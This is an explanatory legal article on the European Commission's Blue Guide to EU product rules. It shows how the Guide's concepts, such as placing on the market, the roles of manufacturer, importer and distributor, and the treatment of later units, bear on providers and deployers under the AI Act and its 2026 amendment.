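# The EU's Blue Guide on product rules and how it applies to AI systems

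## What the Blue Guide is and what weight it carries for the AI Act

The Blue Guide is the European Commission's handbook on EU product law. It explains the rules and concepts shared by dozens of separate laws on toys, lifts, radios, medical devices and other goods, such as who counts as a manufacturer, when a product reaches the market and what the CE marking means. The current edition, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 29 June 2022 as Notice 2022/C 247/01. DG GROW, the Commission department for industry and the internal market, maintains it.

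The Guide matters for artificial intelligence because the EU built its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on the same model as its product laws. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems tied to an already regulated product (Annex I of the Act) and systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III). Most of those duties rest on the "provider", the Act's equivalent of a manufacturer, who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Much of the Act's other vocabulary also comes from general product law. The Guide is where the Commission has explained that vocabulary at length, though it did so two years before the Act became law.

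### How an EU product law works

Early EU product laws set out every technical detail, and until 1986 the member states had to agree on them unanimously. In the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a member state could keep out goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community only for a legitimate and proportionate public-interest reason. Since minor technical differences could not justify a barrier, EU laws no longer needed to regulate them. In 1985 the Council adopted the "New Approach", under which a law sets only the essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Some 27 directives followed this approach, compared with about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, but each of the 27 covered a whole field of hazards.

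The Low Voltage Directive, for example, requires an electric kettle to be safe but does not prescribe its wiring. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies set out the technical detail in a harmonised standard. A manufacturer who follows that standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must start by assuming that the kettle meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who chooses another design must show that it meets the law's requirements.

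Before selling a kettle, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the product meets the requirements. EU law has several such procedures, known as modules. In the lightest, which is enough for a kettle, the manufacturer does the checking itself. In the heaviest, an outside body, called a notified body, examines the design and audits the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product, and affixes the CE marking. No authority approves a kettle before it goes on sale. Public control comes mostly afterwards, through market surveillance, in which national authorities check products on sale and can order a recall. In section 1.2.3, the European Commission describes the whole process as a chain in which one weak link endangers the rest.

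The AI Act has every one of these links.

| Link in the chain | General model | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements | The law sets the aim and leaves the technical solution open | Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as risk management, training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy |
| Harmonised standards | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | Article 40 |
| Conformity assessment | By the maker or an outside body | Article 43 |
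| Declaration of conformity | The maker takes responsibility in writing | Article 47 |
| CE marking | Visible sign that the maker declares conformity | Article 48, with a digital marking for systems supplied digitally |
| Market surveillance | National authorities check and correct | Article 74 |

Two acts of July 2008 turned the pattern into a common system, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 governs accreditation, the vetting of bodies that test and certify products, and defines the CE marking. Decision No 768/2008/EC is a template for future product laws, with model definitions, duties for each firm in the supply chain and the set of modules that lawmakers can choose from. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 later replaced the framework's rules on market surveillance. It has applied since July 2021, and its original list covered 70 EU laws.

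The Decision has no addressees and does not bind companies. In section 1.2.2.2 of the Blue Guide, the European Commission calls it a political commitment by the EU institutions, whose provisions take effect only when a later law refers to them or copies them. The duties of an AI system's provider therefore always come from the AI Act, even where the wording dates from 2008. Regulation 2019/1020, by contrast, applies directly, and Article 74 of the Act extends it to AI systems.

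### The Guide's history and legal force

The Commission published the first Blue Guide in 2000 as a manual to the New Approach directives. It revised the guide in 2014 to cover the NLF, again in 2016, and most recently in 2022, mainly because of the new market surveillance regulation. The guide is written for the member states and everyone else who has to work with product rules, including manufacturers, importers, testing bodies, consumer associations and trade unions.

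Several passages in the 2022 edition bear on AI. Section 2.1 covers software, including a test for when an update makes a product count as new, and has a longer treatment of products modified after sale. The edition also deals at length with online sales, where the 2019 regulation had given authorities new powers. Some product laws, such as the directive on electromagnetic compatibility, do not define "end user". The edition explains the term in nearly the same words as Article 3(21) of the 2019 regulation.

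The Blue Guide is not legally binding. In a notice at the front, the European Commission writes that "only the text of the Union harmonisation act itself has legal force" and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations. The Commission acknowledges that the Guide may not match a particular law where that law departs slightly from the common model. The Guide also does not prejudge the position the Commission might take before the Court, so a company could follow it fully and the Commission could still argue the opposite in litigation.

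In practice, the Guide carries more weight than its disclaimer suggests, and critics object to this. *EU's new Blue Guide*, a commentary on the 2022 edition by the law firm Noerr, argues that when the Commission stretches a legal definition beyond its wording and calls the result guidance, it claims a legislative power it does not have. The commentary's example is the Guide's reading of "placing on the market" in online trade. It adds that the disclaimer can look like a mere formality, because even officials often use the Guide without question.

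EU law defines making a product available as a "supply" in the course of a commercial activity. Section 2.2 of the European Commission's Blue Guide counts any offer that could lead to a supply as a supply itself, and gives advertising campaigns for goods already manufactured as an example. An advertisement is plainly an offer, but whether it is already a supply is open to argument. The answer can matter a good deal because a product has to meet the rules in force on the day it enters the market.

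The Commission has a partial answer, because Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020 treats goods offered online as made available if the offer targets end users in the EU. So much of the Guide's reading on online sales has a basis in binding law. Noerr also reports that many of the regulation's rules had appeared in earlier editions of the Guide, as what the firm calls wishful thinking, before the legislature enacted them. This suggests that the Commission often predicts correctly where the law is heading, but it also confirms that those rules were not law while only the Guide contained them. The firm finds the Guide's text on substantially changed products helpful and calls the Guide the best-known aid to interpretation in the field. But it objects that the Commission explains the rules without working through court judgments or the practice of authorities, so the Guide helps least in the grey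 areas where companies most need it.

A provider that follows the Guide has good evidence that its reading of the Act is reasonable, and an authority will seldom object. However, following the Guide is no defence if a court reads the Act differently. A provider may lawfully depart from the Guide, but it should have an argument ready based on the text of the Act.

### What ties the Guide to the AI Act

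The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, was still under negotiation when the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide came out, and it is not in section 1.5's list of the laws that the Guide mainly concerns. The Commission adds in that section that parts of the Guide, above all its definitions and its chapters on standards, conformity assessment, accreditation and market surveillance, may be relevant to other EU product laws where those laws "rely on the same definitions or concepts". The AI Act does so in many places. But section 1.5 gives no reason to apply the Guide's interpretation where the Act defines a term in its own way or regulates something that ordinary product law does not cover, such as general-purpose AI models.

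Recitals 46 and 64 of the AI Act cite the 2022 Guide by name. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. In these recitals, Parliament and the Council adopted the rule in section 2.7 of the Guide that several EU product laws may apply to one product at once, and that the product may go on the market only when it complies with all of them. Noerr's objection has little force on this point, since the legislature has endorsed the Commission's reading.

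In its draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk AI systems, the Commission also refers readers to the Blue Guide. This does not give the Guide legal force, because the guidelines are themselves non-binding, and the draft can still change. But the reference is a fair sign of how the Commission expects companies and authorities to approach the Act's product-law terms. The AI Office, part of the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, leads on the Act, while a different department, DG GROW, maintains the Guide. A reader with a question specific to AI should therefore look first to the AI Office's guidance and use the Guide for the common product-law concepts.

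### Several laws for one product

Besides the low-voltage directive, the kettle already has to meet a directive on electromagnetic interference and another on hazardous substances such as lead. The three rarely conflict, because each deals with a different hazard. Where two laws address the same hazard, section 2.7 gives preference to the more specific one.

Recital 64 applies this reasoning to AI. Existing product laws do not deal with the risks specific to AI systems, so the Act's requirements complement those laws. For example, software that detects strokes in brain scans can be a medical device in its own right under the medical devices regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, because it has a diagnostic purpose. Such software generally needs an assessment by a notified body, and that requirement also makes it a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

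The two laws then set different requirements for the same program. The medical devices regulation requires clinical evidence that the software detects strokes and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act requires, among other things, that the training scans represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software, that the system keep logs, and that a radiologist be able to understand and override its output. Meeting one law's requirements does not satisfy the other's, so a manufacturer with strong clinical results still needs records on the training data.

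A company that must meet both sets of requirements does not have to duplicate its paperwork. Recital 46 calls for flexibility in how a provider meets overlapping duties, and the articles provide it. Under Article 43(3), the company follows the medical device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it. The company may keep a single set of technical documentation (Article 11(2)) and signs a single declaration of conformity (Article 47(3)).

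### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

For now, the company selling the stroke software only has to satisfy the medical device rules on these points, because the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for most Annex III systems and in August 2027 for systems tied to regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the harmonised standards were not ready. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the Council of the EU, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The earlier date applies to a hiring tool, and the later one applies to the stroke software because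 it is an Annex I system.

The amendment also moved the rules for AI in machinery from the Act's high-risk regime to the EU's machinery regulation. The recitals are therefore partly out of date, because they cite machinery, along with medical devices, as a case where the Act and a sectoral law both apply. The rule on simultaneous application still stands, but machinery is no longer a good example of it. The machinery regulation is now the starting point for manufacturers of AI-controlled machines.

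### The planned European Product Act

The framework that the Guide explains is under revision. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission announced reviews of the NLF, the market surveillance regulation and the regulation on standardisation. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes these as three initiatives grouped under the name "European Product Act". A follow-up to an earlier resolution, published by the European Parliament (2026), gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for the NLF and market surveillance proposals. DG GROW runs the NLF review. Its consultation asked about digitalisation, the circular economy and regulatory efficiency, according to LexisNexis' *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision*.

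By early December 2026, only the standardisation part had clearly been proposed. The Commission's proposal, described in October in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), sets clearer deadlines and is meant to cut the average development time for a standard from six years to four. Companies could use interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is being developed. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may fall back on "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself, which Article 41 of the AI Act already allows. These changes could matter a good deal to providers of AI systems, who have been waiting for standards, but Parliament and the Council still have to agree. Interest groups are still pressing for changes. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation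 Regulation* (2026), issued with two other business federations on 3 December, welcomes the aims and calls for a stronger voice for small firms.

The other two parts appear to be running late. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law that would introduce liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. The draft fits the subject of the market surveillance review, but by early December the Commission seems to have published neither that proposal nor one for the NLF.

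A new NLF template would not by itself change the AI Act, because the Act contains its own copies of the 2008 definitions, which stay in force until the legislature amends them. The Guide's explanations could then fit the Act better than they fit newer product laws. A new market surveillance regulation would affect AI systems much sooner, because the Act relies directly on the current one for enforcement.

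## Deciding when an AI system is placed on the market or put into service

The date a product is placed on the market or put into service determines which rules apply, so the provider needs to know it. A kettle manufacturer can usually find the date in its sales records. It is harder to determine for a hiring tool that runs on servers in Oregon and ranks job applicants in Lyon, because no goods cross a border and the software may change every week.

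The AI Act takes its basic definitions from the 2008 template. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making an AI system or general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making available is the supply of a system or model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The template also includes supply for "consumption", but the omission seems to make little difference, so sections 2.2 to 2.6 of the Blue Guide are a reasonable starting point for interpreting these terms.

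### The elements of the test

The supply must be commercial, which under section 2.2 of the Blue Guide means that it happens in a business-related context. A start-up that gives employers its hiring tool for free to win customers is therefore supplying it commercially. A non-profit organisation can also supply products commercially, depending on how regularly it does so, what the products are and what it intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists are not normally commercial.

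Placing a product on the market also requires an offer or agreement, written or oral, to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it. Sale, loan, hire, lease and gift all qualify, but the product must already exist. In one of the Guide's examples, a customer in the EU orders a machine from a catalogue on 1 April 2019. The manufacturer then builds it in China and ships it on 1 June, the day it enters the market. The product need not be physically handed over. When a Dutch hospital buys a finished X-ray machine directly from its American manufacturer on 15 March, the machine enters the market that day, although it reaches Dutch customs three weeks later.

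Software is rarely finished in the way an X-ray machine is. It makes sense to treat a release supplied for real use as the finished product, since otherwise a provider that kept developing its software would never place it on the market. On that reading, a provider places a hiring tool on the market when it signs a contract to supply an employer with a working version, even if the employer's staff first log in a month later, but not when it has yet to build the tool.

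The test applies to each individual product, not to a type of product, and this is the hardest part of the test to apply to AI systems. A unit is placed on the EU market only once, so a machine first sold in Spain is not placed on the market again when it is resold in Poland. But each new unit of an old model has its own date and must meet the requirements that apply on that date, even if the manufacturer has already sold identical units (section 2.3).

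### Offers aimed at the EU

Under section 2.4 of the Blue Guide, EU product law applies to a foreign online seller only if the seller directs its activities to a member state. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough. Authorities decide case by case, looking at the delivery area, the languages offered and the means of payment. Delivery area means little for software, so the other factors probably matter more. The provider of a hiring tool would struggle to deny that it targets the EU if it had a German sales page, prices in euros and a sign-up form that accepts EU companies.

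For goods sold directly from outside the EU, the European Commission dates the placing on the market from the customer's confirmed order for a specific finished product, not from the targeted offer. Yet Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets authorities check a product as soon as such an offer appears. This fits awkwardly with the definition of placing on the market as the first making available, because here the offer has already made the product available before the order is confirmed. The mismatch probably arises because Article 6 is meant to let authorities act early. A provider that may have to prove an early market date should keep a confirmed order as evidence rather than rely on the launch date of its website.

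### Own use, testing and demonstrations

The Guide lists several situations in which a product has not been placed on the market. A company may make a product for its own use, or hand over pre-production units for testing while they are still at the manufacturing stage. An exhibitor may also operate a product at a trade fair under controlled conditions, which means that experts operate it and the public has limited contact with it. A visible sign must then indicate that the product is not yet ready for the market.

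The Guide's exclusion for own use applies only where the law in question does not cover own use, and the AI Act does cover it. Under Article 3(11), a provider puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system directly to a deployer for first use, or when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, in either case "for its intended purpose". A bank that builds a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants has therefore put the tool into service and takes on a provider's duties, even though it has supplied the tool to nobody. The Act thus avoids an apparent inconsistency in the Guide. Under the Guide, products made for own use are not placed on the market, yet in one of its examples a computer manufacturer places its PCs on the market by supplying them to its own employees.

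The timing also differs. Section 2.6 of the Guide treats a product as put into service when the end user first uses it, whereas the Act refers to the supply for that use, which could come slightly earlier.

The words "for its intended purpose" can cover more uses than a provider expects. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it. A company that sells a general office assistant and advertises it to personnel departments may therefore have placed a hiring tool on the market with its first sale.

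The Act has its own exemptions for research and testing. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service, but it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A provider can therefore test a hiring tool on old applications in its own laboratory under this second exemption. A trial on real applicants falls under Article 60, which requires, among other things, the applicants' informed consent and a testing plan approved by the market surveillance authority.

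The 2026 amendment widened this route. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 60 also covers AI in medical devices and the other products in Section A of Annex I. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar trials for the products in Section B, which now include machinery. These trials take place before the system enters the market, whereas an ordinary free rollout to customers counts as supply even if the provider calls it a pilot.

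Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act goes beyond anything in the Guide by applying the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU where their system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a Spanish employer sends job applications to a recruitment agency in Texas, which runs them through its own software and returns a ranked list. Nobody has supplied software in the EU, so under the Guide's test no product has entered the market. The Act still applies because the employer uses the list in Spain.

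### Counting units when no copy changes hands

Counting each unit separately works well for objects with serial numbers and acceptably for downloads, since each customer receives a copy. But many providers keep the software on their own servers and give customers accounts, or let customers' programs send requests through an application programming interface (API). One installation may then serve a thousand employers, and it is unclear whether the provider has placed one unit on the market or a thousand.

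A court is unlikely to hold that a subscription to a cloud service falls outside the meaning of "supply". Section 2.2 of the Blue Guide covers the transfer of "any other right" apart from intellectual property, which would include a right of access. Section 2.3 has the narrower phrase "any other property right", which may not cover a subscription because it is a contractual right. But the AI Act's own definition requires only a supply for distribution or use, and recital 97 lists APIs among the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market.

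It is harder to decide whether a hosted tool counts as one unit or many. The Guide states in a footnote on rented goods that when an owner rents out the same product repeatedly, only the first rental places it on the market. A hosted hiring tool resembles a rented product, so the first EU subscription would set the date of placing on the market for every later subscriber. The comparison is inexact, because customers rent a machine one after another, while subscribers use a hosted tool at the same time. Alternatively, each subscription could be treated as the supply of a new unit, which would better serve the later-units rule's purpose of ensuring that new supplies meet new requirements.

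Neither the Guide nor the Act's definitions specify which of these readings is correct. The outcome could then depend on the provider's technical set-up. If the provider installs a copy on each employer's own servers, each copy looks like a new unit, even though all the employers use identical software for the same purpose.

### General-purpose models and internal use

For general-purpose models, the Commission has given more direct guidance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of placing a model on the market and refer readers to the Blue Guide for the general definition. Six of them concern the supply of the model itself. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in one of these ways:

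- through a software library or package
- through an API
- through a public repository for download
- as a physical copy
- through a cloud service
- as a copy on a customer's own infrastructure

Two more examples cover a model inside a web chatbot or a mobile app that becomes available in the EU for the first time.

All eight depend on when the model first becomes available, so the unit is in effect the model itself, not each copy or account. The European Commission also treats the provider's later development of a model, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The counting problem therefore largely disappears for models. These guidelines deal only with models, so they do not directly support treating hosted AI systems the same way, although that would be convenient.

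A model can also reach the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a system and sells the system in the EU. The Commission treats the model as entering the EU market with the system. Who is responsible for the model depends partly on whether the developer had clearly ruled out distribution in the EU.

The ninth example, internal use, is the most debatable. The European Commission considers that a company also places a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it offers to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to help decide on loans would be covered. If the bank used the model only to summarise the minutes of internal meetings, it probably would not be. A software company that uses an unreleased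 model to write the programs it sells is harder to classify, because the guidelines do not explain when such help becomes essential.

The Commission relies on recital 97, under which the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. In the ninth example, it infers the converse and treats all other internal use as placing the model on the market. But Article 3(10) requires a supply, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone. The Act covers own use under the term "putting into service", which applies only to systems. The Guide's exclusion for own use also weighs against the Commission's reading. A provider could reasonably contest the example in court.

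Ignoring it in the meantime would be risky. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission, which alone enforces the rules for models, has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

### A hiring tool sold before and after the deadline

Suppose an American firm sells a finished hiring tool to its first EU customer, a French retailer, on 10 June 2027. Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the high-risk duties for the tool begin on 2 December 2027. In January 2028, the firm signs up ten more employers in the EU.

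Article 2(1)(a), set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place systems on the EU market wherever they are established, so the firm's location makes no difference. The retailer's tool entered the market on 10 June 2027, before the high-risk duties applied.

The Guide alone does not settle whether the firm must complete a conformity assessment before supplying the ten new customers. If each customer receives its own copy, the Guide's rule on later units would require a compliant product, so the firm would have to complete the assessment first. The retailer could keep using the same software without an assessment. If the firm hosts the tool and the comparison with renting holds, there is no new unit and no new duty.

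However, the Act has its own rule, which takes precedence over the Guide. For high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the high-risk duties began, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". This clearly protects the retailer's tool. For the ten new customers, the outcome depends on whether "systems" means individual units or the product as a whole, which the article does not specify.

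According to recital 39 of the 2026 amendment (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), if one unit was lawfully placed on the market before the deadline, other units of the "same type and model" may continue to enter the market without additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. "Model" here means a product model, not an AI model. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the same reading in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

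A recital cannot override the clear wording of an article, but the two do not conflict here, because "system" can naturally mean a product with many customers. The Act often uses the word that way. For example, a provider registers a hiring tool once, not once for each employer. A court would therefore probably follow the recital. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 do not resolve the question, because they restate Article 111(2) with the old date of 2 August 2026 and do not discuss later units.

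| Sale | Guide's rule on later units | Article 111(2) with recital 39 |
|---|---|---|
| First EU sale, June 2027 | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| New customers, January 2028, same design | New copies must comply; unclear for hosted access | No high-risk duties |
| New customers, January 2028, significantly changed design | Must comply | Must comply |
| No EU sale at all before January 2028 | Must comply | Must comply |

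On this reading, the first sale is decisive, and the number of units a hosted tool consists of no longer matters. The firm may go on signing up employers for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that enters the EU market in January 2028 with a nearly identical tool needs one. The firm's new customers also benefit, because the Act's term "operator" includes deployers. Providers therefore have a reason to make at least one EU sale before the deadline of 2 December 2027 and not to change the design afterwards, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer to applicants. Before the deadline, the firm can redesign the tool freely, provided that it also markets the new version by then. It should keep the dated contract and a record of the version it sold.

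The exemption does not lift the bans in Article 5, which apply regardless of when a system was placed on the market, so the tool may not, for example, infer emotions in the workplace. If the firm intends the tool for public authorities, it must still comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that had only run an Article 60 trial before the deadline would not qualify for the exemption, because such trials take place before a system is placed on the market. The Texan agency may not qualify either. Article 111(2) refers to systems placed on the market or put into service, and the Act defines both terms by reference to the EU, where the agency has only delivered a list.

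## Working out who holds which duties

Once a company knows when its AI system enters the market, it has to work out its role, and it can hold several roles for the same system. A bank that builds a hiring tool and uses it on its own applicants is both the provider and the deployer. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

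Chapter 3 of the Blue Guide describes six roles. A company should go through them in the order of the table to see which apply, because a company that counts as the manufacturer has the heaviest duties whatever else it does.

| Role in the Guide | Criterion | Main duties | AI Act counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (3.1) | Makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name | Compliant design, conformity assessment, technical documentation, declaration, CE marking, corrective action | Provider: Articles 3(3) and 16 |
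| Authorised representative (3.2) | Is based in the EU and holds the manufacturer's written mandate | Keep documents ready for the authorities and cooperate with them | Authorised representative: Articles 3(5) and 22, and Article 54 for general-purpose models |
| Importer (3.3) | Is based in the EU and places a product from a third country on the market | Check that the manufacturer has done its part, add its own name and address, keep the declaration for ten years | Importer: Articles 3(6) and 23 |
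| Distributor (3.4) | Supplies the product without being its manufacturer or importer | Check markings and documents with due care, hold back products it should know are non-compliant | Distributor: Articles 3(7) and 24 |
| Fulfilment service provider (3.5) | Offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, without owning the goods | Cooperate with authorities, act as the EU contact for some products if nobody else does | None |
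| End-user (3.8) | Receives the product as a consumer or for professional use | None under product law | Deployer, if the use is professional: Articles 3(4), 26 and 27 |

If the American firm with the hiring tool signs contracts directly with employers in the EU, it is the provider and there is no importer. If a Belgian dealer is the first to supply the tool in the EU, still under the American firm's name, the dealer is the importer. A second dealer who buys from the Belgian one is a distributor.

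The Blue Guide and the AI Act define an importer slightly differently. In the Blue Guide, an import is a product manufactured in a third country. Under the Act, it is a system that bears the name or trademark of someone established in a third country. The Act's criterion suits software better, because a program may have been written in several countries, while the name on it is easy to check.

The AI Act has no counterpart to the fulfilment service provider because software does not need warehousing. A cloud company that runs the hiring tool on its servers does not fit the Guide's definition. The category still matters for AI inside physical goods, such as a talking toy, because Regulation 2019/1020 applies to the toy directly.

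### Selling under one's own name

A supermarket that sells an own-brand kettle is the kettle's manufacturer, even if a factory abroad designed and built it. Under section 3.1 of the Guide, the supermarket is responsible for the whole conformity assessment, including the parts the factory carried out. It must hold the technical documentation, even if the factory's name is on it. It must also understand the design well enough to take responsibility for it, and it cannot pass that responsibility on to a subcontractor.

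The AI Act reaches this result in two ways. A payroll company that commissions a hiring tool and launches it under its own brand is the provider from the start, under Article 3(3). If the company instead puts its brand on a hiring tool that is already on the market, it becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(a). Unlike the Guide's rule, Article 25(1)(a) applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

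A narrow reading of the proviso fits the Guide better than a broad one. On the narrow reading, the two companies can only settle between themselves who does the work and who pays for it. On the broad reading, a contract can leave the provider's duties with the original developer, even towards the authorities. The narrow reading also fits Article 25(2), under which the original provider no longer counts as the provider whenever someone else rebrands the system. A company that rebrands a hiring tool should therefore assume that the authorities will hold it responsible, whatever its contract says.

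Article 25(1)(a) is also narrower than the Guide's rule, because it covers only high-risk systems. It does not cover a company that puts its name on an off-the-shelf customer-service chatbot, and it is doubtful whether such a company "has" the chatbot developed in the sense of Article 3(3).

### Changing a system or its purpose

Under the Guide, a person also becomes the manufacturer by substantially modifying a product, or by changing its intended use so that different legal requirements apply. In the AI Act, Article 25(1)(b) covers substantial modifications to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, and Article 25(1)(c) covers changes of purpose that make a system high-risk when it was not before. For example, a university that buys a program for sorting library enquiries and sets it up to grade exam essays becomes a provider, because grading is a listed high-risk use. This applies even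 though the university sells nothing and may not have changed any code.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The Guide has no comparable rule. Under the Guide, manufacturers are expected to obtain the information they need from their subcontractors, but they have to negotiate for it themselves.

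The original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Daniel Schnurr examines this exception in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. It is unclear what form the statement must take, or whether the provider also needs technical safeguards to back it up. Schnurr also points out that the Act does not appear to require the company making the change to tell the original provider. A provider with thousands of API customers may never find out, so in practice the duty to help will probably begin when a customer asks.

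### Answering for the whole product

The European Commission says that a company that assembles ready-made parts and markets the result under its own name has "sole and ultimate responsibility" for the product's conformity. Article 25(3) applies this rule to AI safety components. Suppose an infusion pump manufacturer buys AI software that stops the pump before it delivers a dangerous dose. If the software is high-risk and enters the market with the pump under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the software's provider. The same is true if the manufacturer adds the software under its own name after selling the pump. Article 25(3) covers only the products in Section A of Annex I, so it no longer applies to machinery.

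The pump manufacturer can answer for the software only if it knows how the software works. Article 25(4) therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies covered. Suppliers who make tools or components publicly available under an open-source licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms.

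Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers who rule out high-risk uses. CERRE considers it unclear whether such a supplier must still help when a customer builds its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(5) also seems to contain a drafting error, since it protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but not under paragraph 4. Paragraph 3 requires no disclosure, so the legislature probably meant to include paragraph 4.

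### Deployers

The Guide's model fits the AI Act least well for end-users. Section 3.8 of the Guide states that product law creates no obligations for them, though professional users may have duties under other laws. For example, under workplace safety directives, employers must ensure that work equipment is suitable and train staff to use it.

The AI Act puts duties of this kind into the product law itself. Under the provisions on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a retailer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must:

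- follow the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the tool, and if it may present a risk, stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
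- tell applicants that it is using the tool on them

If the retailer also uses such a tool on its own staff, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using most Annex III systems. Deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same (Article 27).

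The duties in Articles 26 and 27 take effect at the same time as the rest of the high-risk regime. But some deployers already have transparency duties under Article 50, which covers deepfakes, for example. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) explains that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The job applicant has no role in the Guide's chain, because nobody supplies the tool to the applicant. Yet the applicant is the person most likely to suffer if the tool is biased. In the version of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(1)(g) brings "affected persons" in the EU within the Act's scope. Unlike a kettle, a hiring tool mainly endangers people other than its user, so the legislature had reason to regulate its use as well as its design. This explains much of Article 26.

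The Guide therefore offers little help in interpreting Article 26. The 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model most resembles a component, such as the heating element in a kettle. Under the Guide, the kettle manufacturer is responsible for the finished product, and the element's maker has duties only if a product law covers the element itself. The AI Act instead regulates the model separately. Under Article 53, a model provider must give documentation about what the model can and cannot do to the companies that build on it. The provider does not carry out a conformity assessment or affix a CE marking.

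The supply chain for models also has fewer roles. The Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, so a European company that resells access to an American model is neither. The only role besides the provider is the authorised representative. Article 54 requires model providers outside the EU to appoint one, but exempts providers of some open-source models.

The rules on modifications also differ. Under the Guide, whoever substantially modifies a product is responsible for the whole product. A company that retrains someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the change is significant, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the company's duties are then limited to the modification. For example, it might add details of its new training data to the original documentation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold for a significant change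 at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few companies that adapt a large model to their own business will come close to that amount.

### Whether a non-EU provider needs a responsible person in the EU

Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1020 allows certain products onto the market only if someone in the EU is responsible for them. That person can be an EU manufacturer, an importer, an authorised representative or, if there are none of these, a fulfilment service provider. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that AI providers outside the EU need such a person, citing Article 74 of the AI Act, which extends the regulation to AI systems.

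The claim is too broad. Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1020 applies only to products under the laws that it lists, or under laws that refer to it expressly. Section 3.6 of the European Commission's 2022 Guide names 19 product areas, including toys, radio equipment, machinery and drones. The Guide predates the AI Act, but the legislature does not seem to have added the Act to Article 4 since. The titles of the Act and of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list the laws that each amends, and neither includes Regulation 2019/1020.

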